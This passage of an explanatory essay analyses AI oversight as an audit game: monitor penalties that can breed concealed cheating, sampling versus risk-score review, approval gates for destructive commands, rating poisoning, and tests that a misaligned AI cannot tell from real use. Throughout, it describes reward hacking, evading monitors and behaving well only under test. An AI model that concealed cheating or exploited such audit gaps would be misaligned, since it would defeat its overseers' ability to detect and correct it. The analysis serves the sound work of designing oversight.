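Without the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. The penalty makes honest work the most rewarding option on tasks the model is confident it can solve, but on unsolvable tasks it makes concealed cheating the most rewarding. The share of cheating that the monitor flags then falls from 90 to 30 percent, and a developer could easily take this drop to mean that the model has stopped cheating. The monitor would have to detect more than 90 percent of concealed cheating for giving up to earn more reward.

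A fine on top of the lost reward helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In this example, the monitor catches 30 percent of concealed cheating. If it also flags 5 percent of honest work, the fine would have to exceed 2.4 times the reward. If it caught only 10 percent of concealed cheating, the fine would have to exceed 16 times the reward. The developer can't work out how large the fine should be from the monitor's flags, because they don't show how much cheating it misses.

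Hochberg finds two remedies that need not favour concealment. One is to repair the flaw that rewards cheating, so that even undetected cheating earns nothing, although developers tend to repair only the flaws they have noticed. The other is to reward the model for reporting that a task can't be solved. A reward of 0.8 beats the 0.6 from concealed cheating, but it also beats the 0.7 from honest work, so the model would report solvable tasks as unsolvable too. Checking more than one report in eight, and giving no reward for those found to be false, brings the expected reward for a false report below 0.7.

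These results come from a simple model, and in Hochberg's simulations concealed cheating that started out very rare did not always spread before training ended. Hochberg reports that OpenAI takes the risk seriously enough to leave the rewards unchanged on training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, so the monitoring measures misbehaviour without punishing it.

### Two hundred reviews for ten thousand outputs

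Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day and its overseers can review 200. If they draw the 200 at random, each output has a 2 percent chance of review. A single violation will probably go unreviewed, but if the model commits 50 in a day, the chance that they review at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

The overseers may instead review the 200 outputs with the highest risk scores. This could catch many more ordinary faults, but reviewers will never see the outputs of a violator that always scores below the cutoff, however long it continues. A compromise is to review the top 150 and draw the other 50 at random from the remaining 9,850.

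| Reviews | Chance of reviewing one low-scoring violation | At least one of 50 | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 2% | 64% | 49 times the gain |
| 200 highest scores | 0 | 0 | no loss is enough |
| 150 highest scores, 50 at random | 0.5% | 22% | 196 times the gain |

The last column comes from the deterrence threshold. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they read, the figure in the bottom row rises from 196 to 393.

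Training probably could not impose such a loss. The coding experiment used GRPO, which in its standard form scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a reviewer catches one answer in a group of eight and the other seven earn equal rewards, the caught answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. In the far more common groups where nobody catches anything, training still rewards the violation.

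The compromise works better for finding faults than for deterring them. On average, reviewers miss 196 low-scoring violations before they catch the first. That takes more than six months if the model commits one violation a day, but about four days if it commits 50. Catching one fare dodger does little to help a train company find the others, but the same model wrote all 10,000 outputs, so after one discovery the overseers can search the logs for similar cases and correct every copy of the model at once.

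Random reviews also let the overseers estimate how common violations are, using the weighted estimator. One violation among the 50 random reviews would suggest about 197 among the low-scoring outputs. Finding none in a day's 50 reviews is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with more than 500. After 30 days with none found, the upper limit falls to about 20 a day. Audits deter and measure violations only if the system can't tell beforehand which outputs will be checked.

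In a small simulation from *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a firm tried to report honestly in audited rounds and overstate its results in the others. The auditor never detected the firm when it knew the audit schedule and always did when it had to guess. The simulation doesn't model what either side stands to gain.

If a second model flags outputs for human review, its false alarms use up the budget too. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find that when there are too few people to review everything an AI monitor flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. If 50 of the 10,000 outputs are violations and the monitor flags 90 percent of them, reviewers receive 45 real violations, plus about 100 false alarms for each percentage point of the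 false-positive rate.

| Good outputs flagged | Total flags | Violations that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 244 | 37 of 50 |
| 10% | 1,040 | 9 of 50 |

A monitor that flagged 99 percent of violations would bring the second figure only to between 9 and 10 with the 10 percent false-alarm rate. Jin and colleagues conclude that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

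### Actions that need a check every time

Sampling works for faults that recur, because the overseers will eventually find one and can then correct the rest. It is a poor safeguard against a single action that could destroy a company's records or empty its accounts, because a random review would probably miss the action, and a review after the event would come too late.

Suppose 120 of the day's outputs are commands to delete data or move large sums. The overseers can hold all 120 until someone has approved them, which leaves 80 reviews for everything else. This rule is predictable, but it covers every command within its scope, just as auditors in Indonesia said they would visit every road project. The overseers should define that scope by what the command does, not by a risk score, because a harmful command can look routine.

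The value of information supports the same rule. If a review costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000. The overseers would need about 150,000 clean reviews to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below that level. At 200 reviews a day, that would take about two years.

If the model issues more such commands than people can read, the company has to limit how many it issues or screen them with a reliable automatic check before they reach the reviewers. Hochberg notes that a harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look harmless, and the list may not include any of those steps. The other 80 reviews should therefore include some whole sequences of actions.

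### Security games for training, testing and use

People can also attack an AI system through the data that goes into it. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to protect training data, to plan evaluations before release, and to decide which model handles which task. They don't test any of these uses experimentally. They mostly treat people and institutions as the players, and their proposal doesn't depend on the AI having aims of its own.

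For training data, the violator is a paid rater who submits misleading ratings of a model's answers. The inspector commits to rules for rechecking ratings, and the violator chooses which ratings to corrupt. Kim and colleagues concede that raters won't know all the rules, but raters may learn whose work gets rechecked, so it is safer to plan for a violator who knows them all.

Random checks are more likely to find bad data when it makes up a larger share of the total. The studies Kim and colleagues cite found that corrupting 1 to 5 percent of ratings can shift a model's behaviour. They also found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to attack the earlier stage of training on general text, however large the collection. If 1 percent of ratings are corrupt, 200 random checks have an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, 200 checks have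 a 5 percent chance of including one, and the chance is lower in real collections, which are much larger. Audits of ratings can therefore rely partly on random checks, but audits of general text need some other way to narrow the search.

For evaluation, the targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are human experts and weaker models. Coding errors may be frequent but mild, while medical errors may be rarer but worse. Solving the game determines how much effort each area gets, and reviewers then probe the model in each area. For deployment, the resources are the models. A company with a few expensive, reliable models and many cheap ones has to decide which tasks get the reliable ones, knowing that an attacker may look for a task that a weak model handles.

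Airport managers can rank their terminals by the harm an attack would do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector of AI ratings would have to estimate how much each corrupted rating changes the finished model, with noisy data and raters who may collude. Evaluators would have to quantify rare disasters rather than average errors. Many tasks also combine several skills, so it is unclear what counts as one target.

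The standard game also assumes that the violator picks a single target, but data poisoning takes many corrupted items in combination. Treating the rater as the target, instead of the single rating, would bring the problem closer to the standard game. One proven case of tampering would then justify rechecking everything that rater had submitted.

### Paying an AI provider

Customers who buy text or code from an AI provider usually can't see which model produced it, so the provider can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer sees a rough sign of quality, decides whether to pay for a closer inspection, and bases the payment on the results. The customer can withhold payment but can't fine the provider.

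In one of their examples, the good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while the bad one costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by inspecting the work, which costs 1. If the customer always inspects and pays 1 for good work, the total cost is 2 and the customer gains nothing. The customer can instead inspect with probability *q*, pay 1/*q* if the inspection finds good work, and pay nothing otherwise. The provider still expects to receive 1 for good work, and the customer's expected gain is 2 − 1 − *q*.

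| Inspection probability | Payment after a good inspection | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

There is no best contract, because the customer can always gain by inspecting less often and paying more, but must inspect sometimes. Saig and colleagues prove that this is true whenever inspection costs money and the customer would need it. The same problem arises in Border and Sobel's model of tax collection, where the collector can always gain by making rewards for honesty larger and rarer. No real provider would work for a 1 percent chance of payment, and few customers could afford to pay 100 times the price.

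Saig and colleagues show that either of two realistic restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists. The first is that the customer can't commit to an inspection probability, so it will inspect at random only if inspecting and not inspecting cost it the same. The second is that inspection can only lower the price, as when a closer look at code reveals bugs. In the example above, either restriction removes the whole benefit of randomness. Under the second, the customer has to offer 1/*q* for uninspected work as well, and the cheapest plan is to inspect every time. Saig and colleagues prove that randomizing still helps in some other cases under either restriction, but they don't know how large the benefit can be.

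The experiments use fixed inspection rules. In one, based on human ratings of answers from three older OpenAI models, the rough sign of quality is whether an answer exceeds 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats a reference answer, but pays 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it. The customer's expected gain is 14 percent higher than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. The provider can predict every inspection but has little reason to avoid one by padding an answer, because it would be trading a chance at 47 cents for a certain 3 cents.

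### Tests that look like real use

Developers also test models before release, when misbehaviour does no harm. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could behave well in any test it recognised and do as it liked afterwards. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show that tests the AI can recognise are worthless, and work out what changes if it can't tell a test from real use.

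The developer in their model can't punish the AI, only decline to deploy it. It runs a number of tests that look exactly like the real task and erases the AI's memory after each one. The AI therefore can't tell whether it is being tested, and has to behave well with the same probability *g* every time. In a test, good behaviour helps it get deployed and bad behaviour gains it nothing. Once it has been deployed, it gains only by behaving badly.

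Suppose a misaligned AI gains 9 from behaving badly in real use, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. The developer deploys it only if it passes all *N* tests. Its expected payoff is

*g*^*N* × (9(1 − *g*) − *g*)

which is highest at *g* = 0.9*N*/(*N* + 1).

| Tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
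| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

With more tests, a misaligned AI behaves well more often, because each task is more likely to be a test. But it never behaves well more than 90 percent of the time, because being deployed would then bring it a loss. Enough tests therefore almost always expose it, while an aligned AI passes them all. This screening works even if the developer can't commit to a testing policy in advance.

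A developer who can commit in advance to a rule for deployment can sometimes profit from a misaligned AI. Suppose good behaviour in real use is worth 1 to the developer and bad behaviour is worth −1. If the developer runs many tests and sets the threshold for deployment at good behaviour in slightly under 90 percent of them, the misaligned AI will behave well at about that rate in real use too, and deploying it is worth about 0.8 on average. Without commitment, a developer who expected to profit from a misaligned AI would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to behave well.

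If the AI remembers its tests, the developer can achieve much the same by randomizing their number, but only by committing to the plan in advance. After the last possible test, the AI would know that the next task was real and would misbehave, so a developer free to reconsider would never want to give that task to an AI it distrusted.

An AI may pick up clues about whether a task is real or a test. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works in the long run if every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. This can take many tests. If the AI misbehaves only when it sees a clue that appears in one test in 1,000, and then only one time in ten, the developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave. The guarantee fails if a clue appears only in real use, such as a customer's live account, because the AI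 can behave well until it sees that clue.

The model also includes only one real task, while a deployed AI may carry out thousands a day. Even an AI that passed its tests honestly might meet situations they didn't cover, so the developer still needs to review some of its work after release.
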